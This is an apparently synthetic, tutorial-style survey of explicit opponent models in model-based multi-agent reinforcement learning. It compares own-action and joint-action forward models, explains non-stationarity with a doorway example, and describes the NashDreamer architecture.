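# Explicit models of other agents in model-based multi-agent reinforcement learning

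## Forward models, other agents and the problem of a changing environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment (the positions of the pieces on a board, say) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the *reward*. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its *policy*, which may name a single action for each state or assign probabilities to several. Learning consists of changing the policy so as to raise the expected *return*, the sum of the rewards over a whole run of the task, or episode. Later rewards usually count for less: with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

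A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to practise or plan. Other agents make prediction harder. Cavolowsky (2025), in *Building Better Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the example of two quadcopters carrying one heavy load, which must synchronise their lift while the downwash from each disturbs the other. To predict the motion of the load, a quadcopter must also predict its partner's behaviour, explicitly or implicitly. It can treat the partner as part of the environment it learns to model, or it can learn how the load responds to the thrust of both machines and predict the partner's actions separately.

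### Several agents at once

The usual mathematical model is the *stochastic game*, which Shapley introduced in *Stochastic Games* (1953). According to Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015), it was the first general dynamic model of a game. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it as a set of agents, a set of states, a distribution over starting states, a transition function $T$ and, for each agent $i$, a set of actions and a reward function $R_i$. At every step all the agents choose their actions at the same time, and together these choices form the *joint action*. The next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, with $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ giving the probability of each next state $s'$. The notation $a_{-i}$ means the actions of all agents except $i$.

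The textbook's running example is a grid on which robots forage for items. Each robot and each item has a skill level, and robots standing next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. A level-1 robot that tries to collect a level-2 item alone fails, but the same action succeeds if a level-1 partner on the other side of the item tries at the same moment.

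Rewards may be the same for all agents, directly opposed (a zero-sum game) or anything in between. A stochastic game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning. If each agent receives only partial or noisy observations, the game is a *partially observable* stochastic game, which describes most card games and most robotics problems.

### Forward models and their two uses

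A *forward model* is a learned function that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. Many authors call it a dynamics model, or a world model when it works on compressed observations, although Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns that people now use "world model" for a much wider range of systems. Model-free methods learn a policy, or estimates of future return, directly from experience, without a forward model. The main reason to use a forward model is *sample efficiency*, which means that the agent needs fewer steps in the real environment to reach a given performance. This matters most where real steps are slow, dangerous or expensive.

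Chaining predictions gives a *rollout*, a simulated sequence of steps that researchers also call imagination. Each step starts from the previous prediction, so errors can compound.

Rollouts can serve as training data. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton (1990) reported results on a navigation task with Dyna, a class of systems that alternate between the real world and a learned forward model of it. The Dreamer family of agents goes further, updating policies entirely on imagined rollouts that a learned reward model scores. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the fourth version, Dreamer 4, on recorded data alone to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

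The other use is search at decision time. Before acting, the agent simulates several candidate action sequences, picks the most promising, executes only its first action, and searches again once it has observed the result. Control engineers call this loop model predictive control. MuZero, which DeepMind built for board games and Atari, searches a tree of possible futures instead. Search requires computation at every move, whereas training on rollouts does the computation in advance and produces a policy that can act immediately. Both uses are harder when other agents are present, because the simulation must also supply those agents' actions at every step.

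### Why the environment seems to change

Suppose two agents are learning to play Rock-Paper-Scissors, an example from Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*. As long as agent A always plays Rock, agent B does best with Paper. As A learns to play Scissors more often, Paper starts to lose. The rules are the same, but the same action in the same situation now brings B a different reward. This is called *non-stationarity*. The environment seems to change from one agent's viewpoint because the other agents are changing their policies.

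*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can change while the game and the agent's own policy both stay fixed, which removes the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms. A single-agent learner can also face a changing environment, for example when a robot's motor wears out, but in that case the transition function itself changes. In a stochastic game, the transition function $T$ stays fixed and only the policies change, so an agent can still learn $T$ if it can separate it from the other agents' behaviour.

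*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveys modelling the other agents as one of several remedies for a changing environment. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe another, which is to let agents learn at different speeds so that the slow ones look almost stationary to the fast ones.

### The two designs as formulas

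The *own-action model* takes the state and the learner's own action, and predicts

$$P(s' \mid s, a_i).$$

With enough data from fixed opponents, this model converges to an average over what the others do:

$$P(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\, \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the joint policy of the other agents. The learner never estimates $T$ or $\pi_{-i}$, only their blend.

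The *joint-action model* estimates the two parts separately. It learns $\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$ from the actions of all agents, and next to it an *opponent model* $\hat{\pi}_j(a_j \mid s)$ for each other agent $j$, whether rival or teammate. Put together, they predict

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \hat{T}(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \hat{\pi}_j(a_j \mid s).$$

A rollout samples the other agents' actions instead of computing the sum. The learner's policy picks $a_i$, each opponent model draws an action for its agent, and $\hat{T}$ turns the joint action into a next state. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) starts from this split of a transition into the other agents' choice of actions and the environment's response.

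The foraging robots show why it helps to model the partner separately from the environment. If the partner tries to collect the shared item 70% of the time, both designs predict that a "collect" by the learner will succeed with probability 0.7. If the partner's policy changes and the figure falls to 20%, the own-action model's prediction is off by 0.5 until new data displace the old. In the joint-action design, the rule that two simultaneous collects succeed still holds, so the learner only has to correct the partner's probability of collecting in the opponent model.

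The product in the last formula assumes that the other agents choose their actions independently, given the state. Two defenders who always shift to the same side violate that assumption, and separate models of them will put some probability on their moving to opposite sides. For such cases, Maisonhaute and colleagues describe group models, which predict the actions of several agents together.

Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, a model-based method for two-player games with hidden information, tested a joint-action model and an own-action model on a modified Rock-Paper-Scissors that doubles the reward of any outcome involving Paper. The joint-action model learned the payoffs perfectly, but the own-action model's error rose during training above its level at random initialisation. They note that in the ordinary game a joint-action table needs only nine transitions, one for each pair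 of moves. Rock-Paper-Scissors is about as unfavourable to own-action models as a game can be, because the result of each move depends entirely on the opponent's simultaneous choice. The gap should be smaller in games where the learner's own action largely determines the outcome.

Joint-action models have their own difficulties. With ten actions per agent, $N$ agents have $10^N$ joint actions. The model must also attribute each change in a scene to the right agent and stay coherent under combinations of actions that were rare in training. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes these requirements for video-like simulators. Most existing world models still treat the other agents as part of the environment.

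*Dreaming Of Others* (2026) uses a third design. It keeps Dreamer's usual inputs, the learner's own observation and action, but splits the compressed state into a part for the environment and a part for a teammate, from which a decoder predicts the teammate's next action.

### Better predictions and better play

Papers on opponent modelling often conflate the question of whether an opponent model makes the forward model more accurate with the question of whether it increases the agent's return.

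Single-agent research gives good reason to distinguish a forward model's predictive accuracy from the return it helps an agent earn. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert and colleagues (2020) trained many forward models for two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run, and found that predictive accuracy often did not correlate with return. They attributed this to the different training objectives, since the model learns to make the observed data likely while the policy learns to collect reward. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) explain that an agent may seek out the few states in which an accurate model is wrong, or behave in ways that never expose a poor model's errors.

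Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Training in Imagination* that, under smoothness assumptions, the errors of the learned dynamics and reward models bound the gap between a policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. The bound held in all 525 configurations they tested, but it was loose: the median gap was about 1.5% of what the bound allowed. A small model error therefore guarantees a small gap, but a larger error may lead to a large gap or almost none.

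With several agents, better prediction and higher return may fail to go together for further reasons. Predicting a rival perfectly does not change the return in states where all of the learner's actions earn the same. An opponent model can also improve play without changing the forward model, because the policy can take the other agents' predicted actions as an extra input. The method of Zhang and colleagues uses its opponent models both to generate rollouts and to inform the policy's choices. If return rises after adding such a model, further tests are needed to tell which use was responsible.

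### What the learner can observe

How hard it is to obtain an opponent model, and whether the agent needs one at all, depends on the information available.

A single program that trains all the agents together has access to every policy, so its simulator needs no opponent model during training. In NashDreamer, for example, each imagined step samples both players' moves from their actual current policies. Such training is usually *centralised*, meaning that it uses the observations and actions of all agents even if each later acts on its own observations alone. This approach is limited when a trained agent later meets an agent that was not part of the training. Agents that must learn while deployed among unfamiliar agents cannot use centralised training at all.

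In many settings the learner can observe other agents' actions but not their policies. It can then learn an opponent model by ordinary supervised learning, with the state as input and the observed action as the target. Zhang and colleagues work in this setting, but they also let the learner send a state, real or simulated, to another agent and receive the action that agent would take. They count these requests separately from environment steps, as "opponent sample complexity". This matters when comparing results, because a method can use few environment steps but many requests.

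Sometimes the learner sees neither the policies nor the actions of other agents. Albrecht and colleagues give the examples of a robot footballer who has to infer a pass from the movement of the ball, and a trader who sees prices but not who bought or sold. Holeček and Lisý argue that an agent in this position cannot tell the rules of its environment from its opponent's policy, because different rules combined with a different opponent could produce the same data. They conclude that centralised training is mathematically necessary. This holds for recovering $T$, but an agent that only needs forecasts against an opponent whose policy stays the same can use a model of the combined effect of the rules and the opponent.

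### Test environments

Three families of test environment recur in the experiments. One is particle worlds, which are simple two-dimensional simulations where a few disc-shaped agents chase one another, spread out over landmarks or send signals.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate agent with limited sight controls each allied unit, while the game's built-in scripts control the enemies, so the only other agents whose policies change are teammates. As Maisonhaute and colleagues note, learners that ignore one another have done well on SMAC, which makes it a less demanding test of opponent modelling than its complexity suggests.

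The remaining family consists of small card and board games. In Goofspiel, players bid cards simultaneously for prizes. Leduc poker is poker with a six-card deck, Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe hides each player's marks from the other, and Battleship is the familiar guessing game. Several of these games are small enough for researchers to compute exactly how much each player could gain by switching to the best possible reply, which measures the quality of play independently of the choice of test opponents.

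## Forward models that see only the learner's own action

The own-action model is easier to build, because any single-agent model-based algorithm produces one when its user ignores the other agents. The model learns from recorded experience to predict the reward and the next state from the current state and the learner's action. The records do not separate the effects of the environment's rules from the effects of the other agents.

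### What the model learns

Against fixed opponents, the model's predictions of the reward are an average, like its predictions of the next state. Luo, Jiang and Lu (2023), in *Model-Based Decentralized Policy Optimization*, write the reward from one agent's viewpoint as an average over what the others do:

$$\bar{R}_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

Most training data, however, span a period in which the others were learning too. Suppose the data come from several phases, the others followed the joint policy $\pi^k_{-i}$ in phase $k$, and the learner took action $a_i$ in state $s$ a total of $n_k(s, a_i)$ times during that phase. A model that gives every record equal weight then converges to

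$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_k \frac{n_k(s, a_i)}{\sum_l n_l(s, a_i)} \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\, \pi^k_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s).$$

The weights in this average differ from action to action. If the learner tried one action mostly early in training and another mostly late, the model predicts the first action's outcome against the opponents' early policies and the second's against their late policies. An agent that uses these predictions to choose between the two actions is comparing outcomes against different opponent policies.

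Even with fixed policies, the average can mislead if the others act on something the learner cannot see. For example, a robot might give way at a doorway unless it is running late, which happens on one day in ten. For the first meeting of the day, a forecast that it will yield with probability 0.9 is right. Once it has refused, it must be late and will refuse again that day, but a model that looks only at the current scene still predicts 0.9. A model with a memory of earlier observations can learn to infer this. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) show in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a complete state description would have to include the true state of the environment and everything each other agent has observed and done so far.

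### How the model goes out of date

Now let the learner meet another robot at a doorway that only one of them can use at a time. The learner can "go", which earns +1 if the other robot yields and −1 if it does not, or "wait", which earns 0. In the training data the other robot yielded 90% of the time, so the model values "go" at

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8.$$

Since then the other robot has learned to yield only 40% of the time, and the true value of "go" is

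$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times (-1) = -0.2.$$

The learner should now wait, but its model still predicts a much higher value for going. If it also trains its policy on rollouts from this model, it will train on thousands of simulated encounters in which the other robot behaves as it used to.

The size of such an error has a simple limit. For a given state and action, the old and new averages use the same $T$ and differ only in the probabilities of the others' actions. Passing those probabilities through $T$ can make some of the differences cancel but cannot enlarge them, so

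$$D_{TV}\big(P^{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s, a_i),\, P^{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s, a_i)\big) \le D_{TV}\big(\pi^{\text{old}}_{-i}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi^{\text{new}}_{-i}(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The error in the expected reward is at most this distance times the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. At the doorway the distance is 0.5 and the gap is 2, which allows an error of 1.0, exactly the difference between 0.8 and −0.2. The error reaches its limit because the reward for "go" depends entirely on what the other robot does. If the doorway were wide enough for both, the same change of policy would cause no error at all.

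Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition*, prove a related result for agents that learn together. They measure how much the others' joint policy changes between updates by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the divergence is at most $\delta$, one agent's apparent transition probabilities move by at most $2 \ln 2 \cdot \sqrt{\delta}$ in total variation distance. The bound is informative for small policy changes. For a robot whose yielding rate moves from 50% to 55%, the bound is about 0.1 and the actual shift is 0.05. For the jump from 90% to 40%, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance.

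When many agents each change their policies slightly, their joint policy can change a lot. If nine other agents choose independently and each shifts its policy by 0.05, their joint policy can shift by as much as 0.37. Luo and colleagues make the same point about learning without a model.

How long the error lasts depends on how the learner stores its data. The model's value for "go" falls from 0.8 towards −0.2 as the share of new records grows, and it crosses zero when 80% of the records are new. If the learner keeps only its latest 1,000 attempts at "go", it makes 800 more attempts, each losing 0.2 on average, before the model predicts that waiting is better. If it starts with the same 1,000 records and never discards any, it makes 4,000 more.

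In that case the learner eventually discovers its mistake, because it keeps trying the action it overvalues. The opposite mistake can last much longer. If the other robot used to yield 40% of the time and now yields 90%, the model still assigns "go" a value of −0.2, and the learner waits. While it waits, it collects no new records of "go", so only deliberate exploration can correct the model. An agent that makes 5% of its choices at random would try "go" on only one visit in forty.

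### Rules and habits

The own-action model has no separate part for the other agents, so it cannot be repaired by correcting only the part that changed. More data of the same kind would not separate the other agents from the rules, because, as Holeček and Lisý argue, a different combination of rules and opponent can produce the same records.

Suppose the doorway records show that "go" succeeded 90% of the time. The doorway may be narrow, with another robot that yields nine times out of ten. Or it may be wide enough for both robots, with a door that jams one time in ten whatever the other robot does. Both explanations fit the records, but if the other robot starts yielding less often, the value of "go" drops to −0.2 in the narrow doorway and stays at 0.8 in the wide one.

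An alternative of this kind always exists. For any true dynamics $T$ and any fixed policies, define a second environment in which the others' actions make no difference:

$$T'(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) = P(s' \mid s, a_i) \quad \text{for every } a_{-i}.$$

If the data contain only the learner's own actions, $T'$ and $T$ fit them equally well, so the data alone can never show that the other agents matter. If the averages drift over time and the learner assumes that the rules are constant, it can conclude that another agent's behaviour is changing, but it still cannot tell how the outcome depends on each of the other agents' actions.

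Holeček and Lisý call this "policy-physics entanglement" and say the learner obtains a "joint-system model" rather than an "environment model". A learner that tries to infer the opponent's moves from outcomes faces a second problem, because it cannot distinguish moves that lead to the same distribution over next states. This does not affect forecasting the next state, since the prediction is the same either way.

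In a competitive game, they add, a strong opponent will look for the actions on which the learner's model is most wrong. A rival at the doorway could yield reliably for a while and then stop. They also describe how, in Battleship, a model that averages over past opponents may link the layout of the opponent's fleet to the learner's own layout because the two happened to go together in past games. A hit or miss that contradicts this link then leaves the model in a state from which its later predictions are meaningless. They give this as an illustration and report no measurement of it.

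Their modified Rock-Paper-Scissors test does measure the effect. They trained a joint-action model and an own-action model with the same architecture, training objective and policy learning method, for 1,000 gradient steps and with 10 random seeds (independent repeat runs). At each checkpoint they scored four batches of 2,058 rollouts. Within 100 steps, both models learned to predict when the game ends and which moves are legal. Both also learned to predict the observations, the joint-action model in about 200 steps and the own-action model in about 600. The lasting difference was in predicting the reward, where the own-action model's error climbed to about 1.0 instead of falling to zero, in a game where the largest win or loss is 2. The paper's main text doubles the outcomes that involve Paper and an appendix doubles those that involve Scissors, but the two versions are the same game with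 the moves relabelled.

Even an own-action model that predicts averages perfectly will make some error here. With Paper doubled, the equilibrium is to play Rock 40%, Paper 20% and Scissors 40% of the time, and every move then earns 0 on average. A model that correctly predicts 0 is still off by 0.96 on average, because individual rounds are won and lost. The final figure of 1.0 is therefore close to what an accurate average would score, and it mainly shows that an average cannot predict single outcomes. This does not explain the rise during training, which Holeček and Lisý attribute to the reward's dependence on the history of play. Both players' policies changed throughout training, so the average that the model had to learn changed too.

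By the identifiability argument, an own-action model cannot be reused with new opponents or used to predict what would happen if the current ones behaved differently.

### Why leave the other agents out

The main advantage of an own-action model is that it needs only the learner's own observations and actions, so it can be used when the learner cannot observe what other agents do. Robots from different manufacturers, for example, may have no communication channel and no way to tell which action another robot has just chosen.

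The model also has the same inputs and outputs however many agents there are, whereas a model of the whole group has to represent every agent's actions and often their observations. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou, 2025) uses separate rollouts for each agent, partly to save memory. Its system, MATWM, predicts the next state from one agent's own compressed observations and action, and treats the other agents like computer-controlled enemies in an Atari game. (MATWM also predicts teammates' actions, but passes those predictions to the policy rather than the forward model.) Separate rollouts are also meant to keep hidden information out of training. When all agents share one simulated world, its internal state may contain facts that an individual agent could never observe, and a policy trained there may come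 to depend on them.

Leaving out the other agents' actions keeps the model small but does not ensure that its predictions are accurate. The more agents there are, the further their joint policy can move between updates, so the model may go out of date faster. For this reason, Deihim and colleagues expected their design to make non-stationarity worse. During training, performance occasionally dipped and recovered, and they suspect that the model was falling behind the agents' changing policies.

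### Whether a slow model steadies learning

A model that lags behind can also help. Suppose the robot at the doorway alternates between yielding 90% and 40% of the time, switching after every round of training. An agent whose model always reflects the previous round goes in the 40% rounds and waits in the 90% rounds, and earns −0.1 per encounter on average. A slower model settles near the average yielding rate of 65% and values "go" at 0.3, so the agent always goes and earns 0.3 on average.

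Niedziółka-Domański (2026), in *A Case for Decentralized Model-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a study presented at the computational science conference ICCS, builds on this idea. If an agent acts on its internal model, a change in the other agents' policies affects its behaviour only after the model has adjusted. The agents therefore react to one another less abruptly. In the proposed algorithm, each agent learns an own-action model and a state-value function $V$, an estimate of the return it can expect from a state under its current policy. To choose an action, it predicts the reward $\hat{r}$ and next state $\hat{s}'$ for each option and takes the one with the highest

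$$\hat{r} + \gamma V(\hat{s}'),$$

apart from occasional random choices. It looks only one step ahead, because errors would compound over a longer rollout.

The test was cooperative navigation, a particle-world task in which agents must spread out to cover landmarks without colliding. The baselines were independent DQN (deep Q-network), a model-free method in which each agent learns the value of its actions from its own experience, and MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which learns its value estimates by centralised training.

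| Agents | Training episodes | Against independent DQN | Against MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200,000 | DQN did not improve | better |
| 4 | 1 million | DQN failed to solve the task | comparable |
| 8 | 300,000 | not compared | comparable |

Matching MADDPG without using any other agent's data is a good result for so simple a method, but the evidence is narrow because all the comparisons come from this one task. A separate trial in Pursuit, where agents with limited sight hunt moving targets on a grid, had no baselines. The paper does not state how many random seeds the curves are based on, and it does not compare the method with any that models the other agents. Niedziółka-Domański acknowledges that the claim about stability should be backed by measures such as the rate of policy change, and that the effect of the size of the replay buffer (the store of past experience used for training)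 still needs to be tested.

Cooperative navigation also suits an own-action model. Each agent sees where all the others are, and Luo and colleagues note that knowing their general direction is enough to choose a landmark.

In 2024, Niedziółka-Domański and Bylina compared an earlier version of the algorithm with DQN in *An environment model in multi-agent reinforcement learning with decentralized training*, using the same task with different numbers of agents. With one agent, both reached similar final rewards, but DQN got there much faster. With three agents, the model-based method finished ahead, and with four and six, it improved while DQN went round in cycles. They conclude that the model-based method's advantage comes from coping with other learning agents, since DQN learns more efficiently when alone.

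Another explanation fits the same results. DQN trains its value estimates on replayed experience, which includes the other agents' old behaviour. The model-based method replays old experience only to train the forward model and trains $V$ on the newest step, so it could be outperforming DQN because its values are more up to date. In the 2024 version the buffer held just the last 1,000 steps, or about 31 episodes of 32 steps, so the forward model's data were recent too. Any lag must have come from the network adjusting gradually.

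Luo and colleagues ran a fairer test of the forward model by comparing theirs, over five seeds, with independent PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a model-free method that also updates each agent's policy only on its latest data. Their own-action model has an extra input, a random variable $z$ that stands for everything the agent cannot see, including the others' policies. They intend the learned rules to stay constant while only the distribution of $z$ shifts.

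They first prove that practising on a slowly updated model gives a tighter bound on how much an agent's observations can change between rounds. They then measure this change in a small random game with three agents and find it much lower in the simulated data than in the experience of the PPO agents. The ICCS study lacks this kind of stability measurement.

A second theorem bounds the error from using an old model. The gap between an agent's return in the model and its return in the next round of real play is at most $2 r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times a weighted sum of four quantities, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Training can keep three of them small: the error in the learned transitions (weight $\gamma$), the change in the agent's own policy (weight 2) and the error in the learned distribution of $z$ (weight 2). The learner cannot control the fourth, $\epsilon_\psi$ (weight 1),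 which is the amount by which the true distribution of $z$ changes before the next round.

In experiments on the random game and particle-world tasks, the slow model generally beat independent PPO. In multi-agent MuJoCo, where each agent controls some of the joints of one simulated robot, it did about as well as PPO, and worse in some tasks. Luo and colleagues attribute this to neighbouring joints strongly influencing one another, which makes $\epsilon_\psi$ large. A slow model thus seems to help when changes in the other agents have mild effects, but to lose its advantage when the agents depend closely on one another.

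Their remedy is a further network that learns to predict the next distribution of $z$ from those of the last several rounds. At the doorway, a yielding rate that had fallen from 90% to 80% to 70% would give a forecast of about 60%. With this addition, the method beat independent PPO on the MuJoCo tasks as well. In two exercises from a football simulator, the scoring rates were 48% and 27% for a model-free method, 53% and 30% with the slow model, and 57% and 36% with forecasting. The gains from the slow model alone are about the size of the variation between runs. Forecasting also relies on the other agents changing gradually, so it would miss a robot that switched abruptly.

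### Training on recent data

A more common remedy is to change which records the model learns from. The same problem arose earlier in experience replay. Foerster and colleagues observed in 2017 that when agents learn independently, the dynamics that generated the stored data "no longer reflect the current dynamics". Earlier researchers had kept only short buffers of recent experience or had stopped using replay. Both choices reduce sample efficiency, since the agent reuses less of its experience, and can destabilize training.

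Foerster and colleagues proposed two ways to keep the old data. One multiplies the influence of each record by the probability of the others' actions under their current policies, divided by the probability when the record was made. At the doorway, a record in which the other robot yielded gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and one in which it refused gets 0.6/0.1, or 6. The weighted average of the old rewards is then

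$$0.9 \times 0.44 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 6 \times (-1) \approx -0.2,$$

which is the correct new value, without a single new encounter. But the answer now rests mostly on the rare refusals, so it is noisy when the data are few. In games of many steps the ratios multiply and the noise grows. Holeček and Lisý had to cap such weights when training policies on replayed games of Battleship, because learning diverged otherwise. The method also requires the others' policies, which a learner with an own-action model usually does not have.

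The other proposal adds a "fingerprint" to the input, a few numbers that indicate how old a record is, so the learner can treat early and late data differently instead of averaging them. Foerster and colleagues used both methods for value estimates, but a forward model could also take a record's age as an input.

Recency weighting needs neither the others' policies nor an extra input. Deihim and colleagues train their world model on sequences drawn from the buffer with probabilities that decay exponentially with age. Suppose a record's weight at the doorway halves with every 100 later records. The newest 232 records then hold 80% of the total weight, so the model's estimates would stop favoring "go" after 232 attempts instead of 800. They would also be noisier, about as precise as an equal-weight average of 290 records. A faster decay would shorten the delay but add more noise. When Deihim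 and colleagues replaced their weighting with uniform sampling, scores fell in all seven tasks they tested.

They apply the weighting only to the world model. To train policies, they draw rollout starting points uniformly from the whole buffer, reasoning that an old situation is still worth practising if an up-to-date model predicts what happens next. But old starting points can be misleading when agents hold hidden information. Halfway through a card game, the cards left in an opponent's hand depend on how it has played so far, so a position from an old game reflects an old strategy. Holeček and Lisý avoid this by starting every rollout at the beginning of the game, which takes a lot of computation when games are long.

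Recency weighting also has a drawback specific to own-action models. The rules of the doorway have not changed, so an old record is as informative about them as a new one. But because each record mixes those rules with the other robot's habits, the learner cannot discount the outdated habits without also discounting the evidence about the rules.

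## Forward models that take every agent's action as input

A joint-action model is trained on records that include every agent's actions. It learns the transition function $T$ and the reward for each joint action, rather than a mixture of the environment's dynamics and the other agents' policies.

### Why old data stay valid

Suppose again that the records come from several phases of training, and that $n_k$ of the records of the joint action $(a_i, a_{-i})$ in state $s$ come from phase $k$. A model that gives every record equal weight converges to

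$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{\sum_l n_l}\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) = T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

The other agents' policies influenced how often each joint action occurred, but given the joint action, they have no effect on the next state. The learner can therefore keep every record, including the oldest refusals at the doorway, without the recency weights or probability ratios that help an own-action model.

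Old policies still determine which joint actions the records cover. If the other robot never refused during training, the model has no example of a refusal and has to extrapolate what follows one. Holeček and Lisý note that a learned simulator makes such gaps easier to fill, because agents can collect real data with highly exploratory policies while they train their actual policies in simulation.

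The correct prediction can also change with the other agents' policies if the inputs leave out hidden information. In poker, even when a player's own cards are known, its chance of winning after the opponent raises depends on which cards the opponent raises with, which is part of the opponent's policy. A model that takes everyone's actions but only one player's cards will therefore become inaccurate when the opponent starts raising with different cards. NashDreamer avoids this by giving its model both players' observations, assuming that the two players' histories together determine the true state of the game.

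### The error in a single prediction

To forecast the result of its own action, the learner combines $\hat{T}$ with an opponent model $\hat{\pi}_{-i}$. The forecast differs from the truth by

$$\hat{P} - P = \sum_{a_{-i}} \hat{\pi}_{-i}\,(\hat{T} - T) + \sum_{a_{-i}} (\hat{\pi}_{-i} - \pi_{-i})\,T,$$

where the first sum contains the mistakes about the rules and the second the mistakes about the other agents. Taking absolute values, summing over next states and halving gives a bound in total variation distance:

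$$D_{TV}(\hat{P}, P) \le \sum_{a_{-i}} \hat{\pi}_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, D_{TV}(\hat{T}, T) + D_{TV}(\hat{\pi}_{-i}, \pi_{-i}).$$

The first term is the dynamics error, averaged over the joint actions that the opponent model predicts. The second is the distance between the modelled and true opponent policies. Applying $T$ cannot increase this distance, as in the bound for an outdated own-action model.

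An own-action model has a similar bound, with its own fitting error in the first term and $D_{TV}(\pi^{\text{data}}_{-i}, \pi_{-i})$ in the second. Here $\pi^{\text{data}}_{-i}$ is the mixture of the other agents' past policies that produced the records of the chosen action. The joint-action design replaces $\pi^{\text{data}}_{-i}$ with $\hat{\pi}_{-i}$, but its dynamics error is usually larger because the same records must cover every joint action, not just every action of the learner.

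If the opponent model has nothing to go on but the same records, the replacement achieves nothing. Suppose both designs are simple tables of counts, and the opponent model counts what the others did when the learner took $a_i$. Then

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \frac{n(s, a_i, a_{-i})}{n(s, a_i)} \cdot \frac{n(s, a_i, a_{-i}, s')}{n(s, a_i, a_{-i})} = \frac{n(s, a_i, s')}{n(s, a_i)}.$$

The right-hand side is the own-action model's prediction. Estimating the dynamics and the opponent's policy separately from the same records, then multiplying them together, gives the same prediction, including any error due to old data. The split helps only if the opponent model uses more recent or better information than the shared data, and the gain outweighs the extra dynamics error.

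At the doorway, the other robot used to yield 90% of the time and now yields 40% of the time. Suppose the learner fits its opponent model to the last 20 encounters, and the other robot yielded in nine of them. The estimate is 45%, and the value of "go" is

$$0.45 \times 1 + 0.55 \times (-1) = -0.10.$$

The true value of going is −0.20, so the learner is right to wait. If it instead fits the opponent model to the whole old log, it estimates a 90% chance that the robot yields and a value of 0.8, the same as the own-action model. A short window can also mislead the learner, because a robot that yields 40% of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of yielding in more than half of 20 encounters, and the learner would then wrongly go.

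In this tiny game, an own-action model trained on the last 20 attempts at "go" would do equally well, since the rules leave almost nothing to learn. In a task with complicated physics, 20 records would be far too few to learn the physics, but the joint-action design can use 20 records for the opponent and all the others for the physics.

An opponent model can also be kept current with records that an own-action model cannot use. A learner that wrongly waits at the doorway collects almost no new records of "go", but it can still watch whether the other robot yields and update its opponent model each time. If the opponent model has a memory, one refusal can be enough to predict that the other robot is late today. In some cases, the training program already has the other agent's policy and can use it as the opponent model.

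### NashDreamer step by step

NashDreamer is an example of the last case because it trains both players of a zero-sum game. Apart from some deliberate random exploration, which the learning rule corrects for, the second term of the bound is zero during training, so all the error comes from the dynamics.

The forward model trains on complete recorded games. At each step:

1. A recurrent network, which carries a summary of the game so far, updates the summary with both players' latest actions.
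2. An encoder combines the summary with both players' new observations to produce a short random code. The code stands for whatever chance has just decided, such as which card came up.
3. A dynamics predictor guesses the code from the summary alone. Simulated games need this guess, because they have no real observations to encode.
4. Decoders turn the summary and the code into predictions of the reward, the end of the game, and each player's legal moves and observation.

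Alongside this central model, a separate network builds an *information state* for each player, a vector that summarises only that player's own actions and observations. Training requires that one decoder can recover the player's latest observation and previous action from this vector, and that another can recover the whole central state from both players' vectors together. The first requirement matters in games where one player sees more than the other. If one player could see everything, that player's vector would be enough to recover the central state, and the second requirement alone would not force the other player's vector to be useful.

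In a simulated game, each policy picks a legal move based on its own player's information state. The recurrent network takes both moves as input, and the dynamics predictor supplies a code. The decoders then produce each player's next observation, which updates the information states. Decoding errors can accumulate because the decoded observations feed back into the rollout, whereas ordinary Dreamer uses its observation decoder only to provide a training signal.

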